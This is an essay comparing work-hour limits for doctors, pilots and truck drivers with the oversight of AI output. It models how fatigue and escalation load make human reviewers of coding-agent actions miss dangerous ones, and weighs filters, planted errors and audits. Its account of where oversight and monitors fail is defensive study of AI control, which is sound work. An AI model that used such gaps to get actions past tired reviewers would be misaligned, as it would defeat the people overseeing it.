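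In *Impact of work schedules of senior resident physicians*, Barger, Weaver and Sullivan (2023) studied residents beyond their first year, whom the 16-hour limit had never covered. Residents who worked more than 48 hours in a week reported more errors, and the risk kept rising up to 80 hours. HealthDay's *Resident Doctors' Long Work Shifts Could Bring Peril to Patients* adds that even one extended shift in a month was associated with more errors.

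Both studies rely on doctors to report their own mistakes, and doctors can't report mistakes they never noticed. If tired doctors notice fewer of their errors, the true benefit of shorter hours is larger than the reported benefit. But doctors know how long they have worked, and those who believe long hours are dangerous may search their memories harder after a month of long hours. The study of the 16-hour limit also compares 2002–2007 with 2014–2017, and hospitals changed in many other ways between those periods.

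The wider literature has the same problem. Daitch and colleagues reviewed 108 studies of shorter shifts, but only eight were randomised trials. When they pooled the studies that reported deaths, the odds of dying within 30 days were 11% lower with shorter shifts, and 16% lower when the limit was 16 hours or less. In the randomised trials alone, the risk was 2% higher with shorter shifts, close to no difference.

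Better medicine probably explains much of the gap. Hospital death rates tend to fall over time, so comparing patients before and after a reform can make the reform appear responsible for progress that would have happened anyway. When Daitch and colleagues excluded studies that ran for more than five years, the benefit disappeared in the non-surgical specialties but not in surgery.

Comparisons over long periods can also make a limit on hours look harmful when it may not be. A Swiss study, *Changes in operative and in-hospital outcome of proximal femoral fractures* (Tewes, Canal and colleagues, 2026), compared hip operations in 2001–2004 with those in 2016–2019. Switzerland limited residents to 50 hours a week in 2005. Complications rose from 9.1% to 17.7% and deaths from 1.6% to 3.5%. The researchers think the later patients were older and more complex, but the increase remained after they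 adjusted for age and general health. The two periods are more than a decade apart, so the increase can't confidently be blamed on the limit. Swiss surveys also suggest that many residents still regularly work more than 50 hours a week.

Limits have a better record of protecting the doctors themselves. Daitch and colleagues describe a study in which, after the 2011 rules, interns had 24% fewer car crashes and over 40% fewer injuries from needles and other sharp objects. A doctor driving home has no handovers to make and no extra patients, so these results may better show the effect of rest alone.

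### Airlines and trucks

Rules in transport are more detailed than those for doctors. Since 2014, the Federal Aviation Administration has limited the working day of US passenger airline pilots according to when they start and how many flights they make. A two-pilot crew that reports at 8 a.m. may be on duty for up to 14 hours if it makes one or two flights, but only 11.5 hours if it makes seven or more. A crew that reports at 1 a.m. may work for up to nine hours. Pilots must have at least ten hours off before each duty period, with a chance to sleep for eight uninterrupted hours. Cargo airlines are allowed to follow older, looser rules.

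Airline crashes are too rare for crash counts to show whether these rules have prevented any, so researchers can only check the reasoning behind the rules. Honn and colleagues (2016) had 24 pilots spend two nine-hour days in a flight simulator, one with a single long flight and one with five short ones. The pilots were more tired after the five flights, which supports a shorter day for crews with many landings.

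After ten hours off, American truck drivers who carry goods may drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour window. They must take a 30-minute break after eight hours of driving. They must stop driving once they have worked 60 hours in seven days, or 70 in eight, and a 34-hour break resets that count.

Truck crashes are frequent enough to test some limits on duty hours. In 2013 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration required the 34-hour break that resets a driver's weekly hours to include two nights, so that drivers could sleep at times that suit their body clocks. Congress suspended the change in 2014 and ordered a study of it. The study followed more than 200 drivers and in 2017 reported no net benefit for safety or fatigue.

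Enforcement has had mixed results as well. Most drivers have had to record their hours electronically since December 2017, which makes cheating much harder than it was on paper. Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) found that drivers broke the hours rules far less often afterwards, but that crashes didn't fall. At small companies, drivers were caught speeding and driving unsafely more often. Many drivers are paid by the mile, so those who can no longer work past the limit have a reason to drive faster. The limits compress work here too, even though the job involves no handovers.

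Fatigue risk management is an alternative to fixed limits. An airline that wants to fly a route outside the standard rules can collect evidence about how tired its crews become on that route, using sleep diaries, wrist monitors, reaction-time tests and crews' own reports. Mathematical models of sleep and the body clock help predict which schedules will be most tiring. The airline then designs its own limits and must convince the regulator that they are at least as safe as the standard ones. It must keep collecting data and change the schedule if crews are more tired than expected.

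Fatigue risk management can fix some obvious faults in a fixed limit on hours. A ten-hour day that starts at noon is very different from one that starts at midnight, and a limit that ignores this will be too strict for one or too lax for the other. But a fixed limit is easy to check, and an employer can't argue its way out of it. Fatigue risk management gives the company that profits from long shifts a large part in deciding whether they are safe, and it depends partly on tired people reporting that they are tired.

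### Declaring oneself unfit

Under any limit, some people will be within their hours but unfit to work, perhaps because a child kept them up. Transport rules therefore also place a duty on the individual. US passenger pilots must state before each flight that they are fit for duty, and an airline may not let pilots fly if they report being too tired. Truck drivers must not drive when tiredness has impaired their alertness or is likely to.

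Asking pilots to declare themselves fit to fly brings back the reliance on self-assessment that duty limits were supposed to remove. The declaration will probably work less well after many short nights than after one sleepless night. Pilots who make it before every flight may also start doing so without thinking, much as users approve permission prompts.

There is little evidence on how often people fulfil this duty. For a 2011 report, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general interviewed 33 airline pilots. Twenty-six said they had been fatigued on duty at some time, but only eight of those had told their airline. The sample is small and predates the current rules, but the figures probably overstate how reliably pilots report fatigue, because the eight could include pilots who had often flown tired and reported it only once, and the 26 would exclude any who never realised how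 tired they were.

Landrigan and colleagues cite a survey in which 41% of trainee doctors named fatigue as a cause of their most serious mistake. These trainees recognized the fatigue in hindsight, but had presumably kept working at the time. Some may not have felt tired enough to stop, and others may have had nobody to take over.

An employer can do something about that last reason. Pilots who fear losing pay or annoying a manager will keep quiet even if they judge their own condition perfectly. The airport screeners in the longer sessions were free to stop but didn't stop any sooner when it was busy, and a right to stop is of little use if stopping leaves colleagues with a queue.

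### What carries over to reviewing AI output

The 2004 trial, the clearest success for duty-hour limits, combined much shorter shifts with extra sleep, an additional intern and careful handovers. A company that limits reviewers' hours would need to know which of these it can reproduce.

The interns' extra sleep may be the hardest benefit to reproduce among people who review AI output. The Boston interns gave up shifts of 24 hours or more, but most office reviewers work much shorter shifts. Cutting their day from ten hours to eight would reduce tiredness much less, and wouldn't help someone who sleeps badly at home. A limit would help more with people who approve an agent's actions while on call at night, or freelance raters who work for several companies. For freelancers, it would have to count all their paid work, as the trucking rules do, but a single AI company can't see how long a rater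 has already worked for another.

The most predictable danger of limiting reviewers' hours is that they will have to do the same work in less time. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 outputs in ten hours, spending six minutes on each. If the company cuts the day to eight hours and still expects 100 outputs, the reviewer has only 4.8 minutes for each. To keep it at six minutes, the company would have to add one reviewer for every four it has, or send each reviewer 20 fewer outputs a day. Companies have more control over their workload than hospitals do. A hospital can't postpone treating a patient who stops breathing at 3 a.m., but most pull requests can wait until morning, and a company can decide how many its agents produce.

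Extra accuracy might also matter more in AI review than it did in the Boston units, where colleagues often caught an intern's mistake in time. Someone who reviews AI outputs is often the last person to check them before someone else uses them. If rest does reduce the number of faults a reviewer misses, a larger share of that improvement should reach the people who rely on the work.

Handovers should often cause fewer problems in AI review than in hospitals. A doctor taking over an intensive care patient must learn the patient's history, whereas a rater can judge a pair of model answers without any background. A rater who stops after 80 of 100 pairs can therefore leave the other 20 to a colleague, who is at no disadvantage. The same is true of many scans and small code changes, provided the reviewer finishes the one already open.

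Long agent sessions are different because a reviewer may need to know what happened earlier. Whether a command to delete a folder is safe may depend on what the agent copied out of it two hours before, and the reviewer who saw that is the one whose shift is ending. Large changes spread over several pull requests pose the same difficulty. For work like this, a company would need something like the hour of overlap in Boston, or would need to let reviewers finish a session before they stop. Otherwise, a limit on hours could replace a tired reviewer who understands the job with a rested one who approves the command because it looks routine.

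## How much review one person can do

A limit on hours doesn't limit the number of items reviewers judge, which may matter more. If reviewers become less accurate as their load grows, each extra item makes them slightly worse at judging later ones, so sending more items for review could let more faults through. Researchers built two models of this effect in 2026, and both are useful mainly for showing what an employer would need to know before deciding how many items to assign.

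### When more escalation lets more through

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, considers a filter that gives each of a coding agent's actions a risk score from 0 to 100, lets low-scoring actions run and escalates the rest to a person. A dangerous action can get through because the filter scores it too low or because the person approves it. When more actions are escalated, the filter misses fewer dangerous ones, but the person has more to review and so misses more.

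In this model, the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where ℓ is the review load and C is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to item C. Each item after that lowers their reliability by 2 percentage points, until it reaches 20% and stays there. With a capacity of 25, reliability is 90% at item 30, 50% at item 50 and 20% from item 65 onwards.

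Turan applied this formula to 125 agent actions, most of them hard to judge, to find what share to escalate so that the fewest dangerous actions would get through.

| Capacity C | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating everything was 13 to 17 percentage points worse than the best setting. But Turan assumed the curve instead of fitting it to data from people, so these results only show what would happen if reviewers tired in this way.

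The percentages are also a poor guide to what to escalate. Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, including 52 that only needed someone's approval, and ordinary work would contain a far smaller share. The reviewer's workload also depends on the total number of actions. Escalating 64% of them means 80 requests in Turan's set, but 640 for an agent that takes 1,000 actions in a day. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would judge most of those 640 at 20% reliability.

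### Half the actions or all of them

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and evenly spaced, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25. If the reviewer sees everything, the dangerous actions come at items 10, 20, 30 and so on. The reviewer is certain to catch the first two. The chances of missing the next four are 10%, 30%, 50% and 70% respectively, and the chance of missing each of the last four is 80%. On average, the reviewer misses 4.8 of the 10 dangerous actions.

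Now suppose a filter escalates only half of the actions and lets the rest run.

| What the reviewer sees | Dangerous actions included | Missed by the reviewer | Let through by the filter | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 actions | 10 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Half, chosen by a good filter | 9 | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Half, chosen by a weak filter | 6 | 0.9 | 4 | 4.9 |
| Half, chosen at random | 5 | 0.9 | 5 | 5.9 |

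The reviewer misses about one dangerous action in each of the three halves, so whether escalating less is worthwhile depends on the filter. The good filter cuts the misses by more than half, while the weak one does not reduce them, even though it does better than chance.

The same model gives a rule for when to send a single extra request. An extra request near the start pushes every later item back by one place. If the reviewer sees all 100 actions, this makes them 2 percentage points less likely to catch each of the dangerous actions at items 30, 40, 50 and 60, which adds 0.08 expected misses. The extra request is therefore worth sending only if it has more than an 8% chance of being dangerous, and most permission prompts are probably well below that.

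The order of the items matters as well as their number. If the reviewer judged the half selected by the good filter first and then the other half, they would miss about 1.8 across all 100 actions, slightly fewer than if they stopped at 50. In this model, extra review does no harm when the least risky items come last. A team can sort a queue of pull requests by risk, but an agent waiting for permission needs an answer before it can continue.

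The result depends heavily on how steep the decline is. Among the Norwegian radiologists reading mammograms, reliability fell slowly, from about 89% at the 10th reading to 86% at the 150th. If it fell that slowly here, reviewing all 100 actions would miss about 1.2, and reviewing only the half selected by the good filter would miss about 2.

Reviewers' tiredness could change which filter design is better. For example, Anthropic's automated check has a quick first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first flagged. In tests, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, it flagged 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones.

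Anthropic's agent usually looks for a safer route when an action is flagged, but a company could send every flagged action to a person instead. Out of 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous, the first stage alone would send the reviewer about 93 requests, and both stages together would send about 12. A reviewer who never tired would do better with the first stage alone, which would let through 0.7 dangerous actions instead of 1.7. But a reviewer who tired as Turan assumes, with a capacity of 25, would miss almost four of the dangerous actions in the longer queue and none in the shorter one, bringing the total missed to about 4.6 with the first stage alone and 1.7 with both.

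A little evidence from outside these calculations suggests that selective review can work better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which targeted escalation caught about 15% more true problems than blanket review at the same low rate of false alarms. Attackers can also exploit a high volume of requests, which is another reason to keep the volume down.

A model without fatigue leads to different advice. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers one question at a time. The person's answers are always correct, so too many questions cause delays but never errors. An agent with other work can sometimes gain by asking early, because it can keep working and searching its records for the answer while it waits. If it finds the answer first, it withdraws the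 question. In simulations, coordinating the agents' questions cut total costs by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three simpler rules.

If the person's answers also got worse with each question, asking early would look less attractive, because the person would use up capacity on some questions an agent could have answered itself. Withdrawing a question before the person reads it would save their time and protect the quality of their later answers.

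### Stopping late

So far the reviewer has kept going until the queue was empty. Suppose instead that they plan to stop when their reliability drops to 80%. With a capacity of 25, they should stop at item 35. A reviewer who notices only half of their decline will still feel 90% reliable at that point. They will stop at item 45, when they feel 80% reliable but their true reliability is 60%.

Those ten extra items do more damage than they might seem to. If dangerous actions are equally likely at every position, a reviewer who stops on time misses about 3% of them over the session, while one who stops at item 45 misses about 9%. The expected number of misses after n items beyond capacity is

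p × 0.01 × n × (n + 1)

where p is the share of actions that are dangerous. The formula holds for the first 40 items past capacity. Doubling the number of items past capacity from 10 to 20 therefore almost quadruples the misses. At first the extra items cost little, so a reviewer could go slightly over many times without a noticeable mistake and conclude that it was safe to continue.

| Share of the decline the reviewer notices | Item at which they stop | True reliability at that point |
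|---|---|---|
| Twice the real decline | 30 | 90% |
| All of it | 35 | 80% |
| Half | 45 | 60% |
| A quarter | 65 | 20% |
| None | Never | 20% |

A pessimistic reviewer stops too early, which leaves a colleague five more items to review but lets no extra faults through. People who underrate themselves after a sleepless night are therefore making a safer mistake here than those who are overconfident.

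Nobody has measured what share of their decline reviewers notice, and the "half" in this example is invented. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives some reason to worry that the share is low. Its 36 participants oversaw a coding agent on several tasks, and their confidence stayed flat even though their success at detecting defects varied substantially from task to task. This doesn't show a decline over a session, but people who don't notice that one task is going worse than another may also not notice that the afternoon is going worse than the morning.

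A fixed limit of 35 items would not depend on self-assessment, but capacity may vary from day to day. If poor sleep reduced the reviewer's capacity from 25 items to 10, their reliability at item 35 would be 50%.

### Sharing the work between a person and software

Another approach is to have software track the reviewer's workload and decide who handles each item. Training software to either make a decision itself or pass it to a person is called learning to defer. Most earlier methods assume that the person is equally accurate all day. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in FALCON, the system they describe in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*.

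The simulated person in FALCON first warms up and then tires. Their accuracy after ℓ items is

up to item a: w(ℓ) = w₀ + (w₁ − w₀) × (ℓ / a)²

after item a: w(ℓ) = w₂ + (w₁ − w₂) / (1 + exp(k × (ℓ − b)))

Here w₀ is the starting accuracy, w₁ the peak and w₂ the lowest level. The person peaks at item a, is halfway through the decline by item b, and declines more steeply when k is larger. With one of the researchers' example settings and a session of 200 items, accuracy starts at 80% and peaks at 95% after five items. It is still above 94% at item 50, then drops to about 73% at item 100 and 50% by item 150. Turan's reviewer gets worse at a constant rate once past capacity, while this one stays accurate for a long time and then declines quickly.

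FALCON assigns each item to the person or to an AI classifier based on the item itself and the person's load, which is the number of items they have already judged. It learns by trial and error to get as many items right as possible over the whole session, so it can save the person for hard items that come later.

An employer can also set upper and lower bounds on the person's share of the work. For example, to have the classifier handle about 40% of items, the researchers required the person's share to stay between 55% and 65%. During training, a penalty grows whenever the share leaves that range. The upper bound limits the person's workload, and the lower bound keeps the software from handling every item.

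Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four earlier methods on four collections of images. Averaged over every way of dividing the work, from all human to all AI, FALCON's accuracy was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier method. The advantage was larger when the simulated people tired faster. These are the average accuracies on one collection, after the researchers trained every method on the fatigue pattern in question.

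| Simulated person | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Stays above 80% accurate | 79.6% | 78.8% |
| Tires at a normal rate | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Tires rapidly | 72.4% | 67.4% |

When the person stayed accurate, dividing the work was no better than giving it all to the better of the two. The comparison also favours FALCON, because the simulated people tired along the same kind of curve that the researchers built into its training.

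Zhang and colleagues describe another test under the heading "Real-world Human Studies", but it had no new human participants. They took a published curve in which radiologists' rate of correct recalls falls from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, and applied the same pattern to a simulated person classifying images of colon tissue. FALCON again did best. This shows that it works under a decline of a realistic size, but not that it would help a real person.

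The curve comes from *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* (Cowley and Gale, 1997), which analysed a British scheme in which radiologists test themselves on a set of mammograms. Performance fell after 70 or 80 minutes. *The time course of cancer detection performance* (Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues, 2011) interprets this fall as a rising threshold for recalling a woman, so it may reflect caution more than lost ability. In the 2011 paper's own data from seven readers, the recall rate was 2.3 percentage points higher for the first ten cases after a long break than for the next ten, which is very early for fatigue. FALCON's simulated person, by contrast, makes more errors of every kind as they tire.

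A more basic problem with applying FALCON to AI review is that it could remove the check on the AI just when the queue is longest. FALCON hands items to the classifier when the simulated person tires, which is sensible if the classifier is then more likely to be right. In AI review, this would mean letting the AI decide on its own output, which people review because it might be wrong. A second AI system that makes different mistakes would be a better fallback. For an action that can't be undone, the agent could also wait for a rested reviewer.

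### Rest, fresh mistakes and learning

Neither model lets the reviewer recover during a session. In FALCON, people start each new session fresh, as if after a night's sleep, and Turan's reviewer never rests. Adding a break could change the advice. If the reviewer in the example rested after item 50 and came back fully fresh, they would miss about 1.8 when reviewing all 100 actions, slightly fewer than when reviewing only the half selected by the good filter without a break. If the break did nothing, they would still miss 4.8.

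The evidence suggests that a short break may be far from enough to restore someone fully. In *The impact of rest breaks on subjective fatigue in physicians*, hospital doctors in Vienna felt less tired in the half hour after a break than in the hour before it, but the difference was gone after 60 to 90 minutes. The study did not measure how well they worked. *Face matching in a long task* measured accuracy by asking people whether two pictures showed the same person. They started at just over 80% correct. On pairs showing different people, accuracy then fell close to 50%, as participants answered "same" more and more often. Five-minute breaks made no detectable difference.

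The models' assumptions about fresh reviewers are also generous. In Turan's model, the reviewer makes no mistakes until item C, which Turan acknowledges is optimistic. FALCON's simulated reviewers make mistakes from the start, but they begin at 65% to 90% accuracy. If the reviewer in the example caught dangerous actions at the same rate as the testers in Anthropic's study (17% in the first 50 items and 5% after that), they would miss 8.9 of the 10 dangerous actions when reviewing everything and 8.5 with the good filter. For such a reviewer, the number of items makes little difference, and the company should first find out why they miss so much when fresh.

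In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants ran tests and inspected the agent's output, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect. This suggests that reviewers with fewer tasks could still miss such defects because they wouldn't know which test to run.

Learning is harder to add to either model because it could make reviewers better or worse. FALCON's warm-up lets people improve over the first few items, but they lose that gain before the next session, and neither model includes a reviewer who gets better over months. A filter also changes what reviewers see. In the example, the good filter raises the share of dangerous actions from 10% to 18%. If misses and false alarms are equally harmful, a sensible reviewer should then flag an action when the evidence favours danger by about 4.6 to 1, instead of 9 to 1. That lower threshold would probably lead them to catch more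 dangerous actions, even if they were just as tired. But they would also see fewer ordinary actions and might become worse at recognising what is normal for the project.

People's accuracy may not decline along a smooth curve. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examined 2,571 online workers who had each labelled 200 small pictures of things such as cats and aeroplanes. Only 18 workers were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half than in the first. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse. Another's accuracy fell to about 15% for a short stretch and then returned to its starting level. A rule based only on the number of items would have been wrong about both workers. However, the pictures were easy and the sessions short, so the study is weak evidence about a long day of code review.

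Mou and colleagues therefore designed software that also tracks whether the person's recent answers were right. In simulations based on three of those workers, it raised the combined accuracy of person and AI by 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points over a system that ignored changes in accuracy. Removing the data on whether answers were right lowered combined accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so most of the gain came from giving the software each worker's usual pattern in advance. The data mattered more when a worker departed from that pattern.

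This software can estimate a person's reliability only from the items it gives them. If it rates someone as unreliable and stops sending them work, it has no way to detect that they have recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending an occasional item to check. They also warn that employers could use the record of right and wrong answers to monitor individual workers. The software would need such a record to work for AI review, where usually nobody knows that an approval was wrong until much later.

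## Scheduling reviewers and checking their reliability

Even if an employer doesn't know how much review a person can handle on a given day, it can arrange the work so that a decline in performance does less harm, and test whether the reviewer is catching faults. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation, audits and planted errors still work when a reviewer's judgement has worsened, because they don't rely on it. Nobody seems to have tested these measures over full working days of AI review, so the evidence comes from other jobs and laboratory studies.

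### Arranging the work

None of the scheduling measures in this table needs reviewers to notice that they are getting worse.

| Measure | Evidence for it | Reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on session length | When bags came quickly, airport screeners missed more planted weapons as a session went on | At ordinary rates they held steady for about half an hour, and mammogram readers for much longer |
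| Enforced breaks | Half an hour's rest fully restored people watching Mackworth's clock | Five-minute breaks made no detectable difference to people matching faces |
| Rotation | A change of task can revive attention | Nobody has shown that it prevents habituation in AI review |
| Less review at night | Radiologists made about 50% more major errors on advanced scans overnight than by day | Patients and staff may also differ at night |
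| High-stakes items early | In laboratory tasks, most of the decline comes in the first half hour | Mammogram readers could tell cancers from healthy tissue almost as well late in a session |

The right time limit depends on how fast the items arrive. For permission prompts that come every few seconds, 20 to 30 minutes is a sensible starting point. There is little evidence for so short a limit on pull requests, which a reviewer can reread. For those, a limit on items per hour might do more good because it prevents hurrying. The European Data Protection Supervisor oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks for people while they oversee a system, and "cool-down" periods for those who make high-stakes or distressing decisions. The checklist gives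 no figure for the workload and no evidence that these measures work.

Breaks should be compulsory, at least when the queue is long, because airport screeners who could choose when to take breaks worked just as long when they were busy as when they weren't. Drivers seem to behave similarly. InterDynamics' *How Accurate is Fatigue Self-Monitoring?* (2023), a newsletter from a company that sells fatigue-management software, mentions an American study in which about 75% of tired drivers kept going. Software that closes the queue for ten minutes would be more reliable than a message suggesting a rest. A short break won't make up for lost sleep, so someone who slept for four hours also needs a lighter day.

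Rotation can mean changing tasks within a day or changing projects every few weeks. Mitchell and colleagues suggest moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same job, which would also keep their skills in use. Yu and colleagues recommend that no single person review too large a share of the agents' code. Both ideas could plausibly slow habituation, but a reviewer who has just joined a project doesn't yet know what is normal there. Rotating people when an agent finishes a job would be safer than rotating them halfway through one.

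The easiest way to improve night review is to do less of it, for example by having an agent spend the night on work that is easy to undo and leave the rest for the morning. For work that can't wait, a company could copy the emergency department whose night radiologists had 24 hours off before their shifts and wrote fewer reports an hour. It should also keep runs of night shifts short, because people judge their own tiredness less reliably after several nights of too little sleep.

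High-stakes items should come early in the reviewer's own shift, regardless of the time of day, and preferably after a few routine items. Reviewers may learn to assume that the end of the queue is always safe and stop looking for errors there. Whoever ranks the items will also put a dangerous change last if it looks routine. Some planted errors should therefore go near the end too.

### Testing alertness before a shift

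The psychomotor vigilance test measures alertness without asking people how they feel. It detected the growing impairment in the two-week experiment on short nights. A shorter version takes about three minutes instead of ten. An employer should compare each result with the same person's results when rested, since sleep loss affects people so differently.

A good result doesn't show that someone will review well. The test detects sleepiness but not habituation or over-trust, and someone who can concentrate for three minutes may still lose focus over two hours. Single results are also noisy, and even daily tests of nearly 400 American interns left it unclear whether longer shifts had made them less alert. A bad result is a reason to offer lighter work or ask about sleep, but it doesn't prove that someone is unfit. The test is probably most useful for people who approve an agent's actions while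 on call at night, when sleepiness is the main worry.

Schedulers can also ask reviewers how long they have slept. Dawson and McCulloch proposed in 2005 that employers treat less than five hours' sleep in the past 24 hours, or less than 12 in the past 48, as a warning. Reviewers must remember and report their sleep honestly, but they don't have to judge their own performance. This is an advantage before a shift, when schedulers need the information, because InterDynamics reports that people judge their performance less accurately before a task than after it.

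However, a person who sleeps six hours every night always meets both thresholds, even though people who spent six hours a night in bed for two weeks became as impaired as someone who had missed a whole night's sleep. Adding a minimum for sleep over the past week would close this gap. People may also lie about their sleep if an honest answer costs them a day's pay.

Employers could also use the kind of software airlines use to predict how tiring a schedule will be. Its predictions mostly describe an average person on a given schedule, so they are more useful for comparing two rosters than for deciding whether a particular reviewer can work tonight. If the roster is the only input, the software also has to estimate when people slept. InterDynamics, which has a commercial interest in such tools, still calls self-monitoring useful alongside them in its newsletter.

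### What planted errors can show

Alertness tests measure the reviewer's condition. To measure the review itself, a company can plant errors in the AI outputs, but it has to remove any that the reviewer misses before they do damage. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A single miss is weak evidence of a problem, though, because a reviewer who catches 80% of errors on a normal day still misses one in five.

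Suppose a reviewer's true catch rate is 80% and the company plants 20 errors. The reviewer will catch 16 on average, but luck will move the score up or down. The typical size of that movement is the standard error:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.09

The standard error is about 9 percentage points, so a fall from 80% to 60% is only a little more than two standard errors and is barely detectable. If the company treats a score of 12 or fewer out of 20 as a warning, about 3% of the time it will wrongly suspect a reviewer who still catches 80% of errors. It will notice a reviewer who has fallen to 60% only 58% of the time.

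At five planted errors a day, collecting 20 takes four working days.

| Planted errors | Working days needed | Standard error at an 80% catch rate | Chance that a reviewer who has fallen to 60% still scores 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 18 points | 34% |
| 20 | 4 | 9 points | 5% |
| 50 | 10 | 6 points | 0.2% |
| 100 | 20 | 4 points | Almost none |

Smaller declines take longer to find. A fall from 80% to 70% reaches two standard errors only after 64 planted errors, or about 13 working days.

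One bad afternoon would barely change a reviewer's four-day score. It would contain two or three planted errors, so a drop to a 60% catch rate that afternoon would lower the expected score from 16 to about 15.5. An alarm based on a single day would not work much better. If it went off whenever a reviewer caught two or fewer of the day's five planted errors, it would go off on 6% of normal days and miss 68% of the days when the reviewer's catch rate was 60% all day.

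Pooling the results can reveal a pattern across a team. If 20 reviewers each see five planted errors a day for 20 working days, the company collects 2,000 results, or 250 for each hour of an eight-hour day. The standard error of each hour's catch rate is then about 2.5 percentage points, so a difference of roughly 7 points between two hours would be detectable. The company could use such a difference to decide where to set a session cap. It would have to place the errors at random through the day, because a few hard ones at four o'clock could look like tiredness.

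Similarly, Anthropic's study of dangerous commands had enough testers (more than 1,000) to estimate the overall rejection rate to within about two percentage points, but one command per tester is far too few to show how careful any of them was.

### Planted weapons and the apparent fault rate

Threat image projection software inserts pictures of weapons among airport X-rays. Its pooled results were detailed enough to link screeners' decline in performance to busy periods. But even four months of data from 41 screeners couldn't rule out a difference of about four points between longer and shorter sessions.

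Nobody knows how many real weapons the screeners in that four-month study missed. About one image in 45 at the airport contained a planted weapon, and real weapons are so rare that almost every weapon the screeners saw must have been a test.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people who searched pictures for tools missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Planting errors in the outputs makes faults more common, so it probably changes how people review.

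Suppose a reviewer sees 100 outputs a day, of which two are faulty. Adding five planted errors more than triples the fault rate, from 2 in 100 to 7 in 105. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, a reviewer who counts the planted errors as faults should flag an output when the evidence is at least 14 times as likely to come from a faulty output as from a sound one, instead of 49 times. For an ideal reviewer with a d′ of 2.5, that would raise the catch rate from 38% to 58%. False alarms would rise from about one every four days to one a day.

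Planted errors might therefore help reviewers catch more real faults, with a modest increase in false alarms. They also make reviewers' scores a poor guide to how well they would perform without planted errors. A company that plants errors for a month and then stops should expect the catch rate to fall, even if reviewers are well rested. Continuing to plant errors at a steady rate would work better, and would also make results comparable from month to month.

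The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If a company reuses a small set of errors, reviewers will start to recognise them, and their scores will rise while their catch rate for real faults stays the same. Mistakes that earlier reviewers missed are a good source, since the company knows they can fool someone.

### Second readers and audits

A second reader can both reveal and correct a first reader's mistake. If two people each catch 80% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 4%. In practice some faults are hard for everyone, so the gain is smaller. As in English breast screening, each reader can help the other even if neither realises they are tired.

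The second reader should reach a decision before seeing the first reader's. The EDPS recommends that more than one person independently oversee decisions with legal effects or a serious impact on people's rights, and that organisations record how often they disagree. If the first reader chooses which items get a second reading, the checks again depend on that person's doubts. It is better to select a random sample for second reading, plus everything in the highest-risk category.

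EDPS also recommends auditing a sample of past decisions, such as 10%, that includes different kinds of outcome. Measuring a catch rate this way is slow. If two of every 100 outputs have real faults and reviewers see 100 a day, a random 10% sample contains one fault every five days on average. Collecting 20 faults would take 100 working days, compared with four days using planted errors. An audit does use real faults, although the auditor will miss some too. If reviewers catch far more planted errors than real ones, the planted errors are probably too easy.

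### Telling reviewers how they did

Planted errors and audits let a company tell reviewers about their misses, which they would otherwise rarely hear about. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, report that people sustain their attention better when they learn about both their hits and their false alarms. In some of the studies they reviewed, the benefit lasted after the feedback stopped. But in the three recent experiments with students, feedback slowed the decline in two and had no effect in the third.

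The company can tell reviewers immediately whether they caught a planted error, but it should base feedback about trends on monthly scores, which are steadier than weekly ones. A weekly score based on 25 planted errors has a standard error of 8 points, so a reviewer's drop from 84% one week to 76% the next is most likely due to chance. Telling that reviewer they are slipping could make them distrust an accurate self-assessment.

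Feedback also gives reviewers something to compare their impressions with. A reviewer who predicts their monthly score and then sees the real one may learn that they are usually too confident, though nobody seems to have tested whether this improves self-assessment among people who review AI output. Yu and colleagues suggest a dashboard that shows reviewers changes in their approval rate alongside data on defects that appeared later. The defect data are essential because a rising approval rate could mean that the agent has improved rather than that the reviewer has become less careful.

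### Records of review time and approvals

Companies can collect records of reviewers' work without planting test items or asking reviewers how they feel. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for review times that don't increase when the agent's work becomes more complex, reviewers who disagree with the agent less and less often, and reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Yu and colleagues suggest having someone else inspect long runs of approvals by one reviewer.

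A company can learn little from a long run of approvals unless it knows how common faults are. If one command in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer has a 37% chance of approving 100 commands in a row, and a 5% chance of approving 300. An alarm after 50 straight approvals would mostly interrupt people who were doing their job properly.

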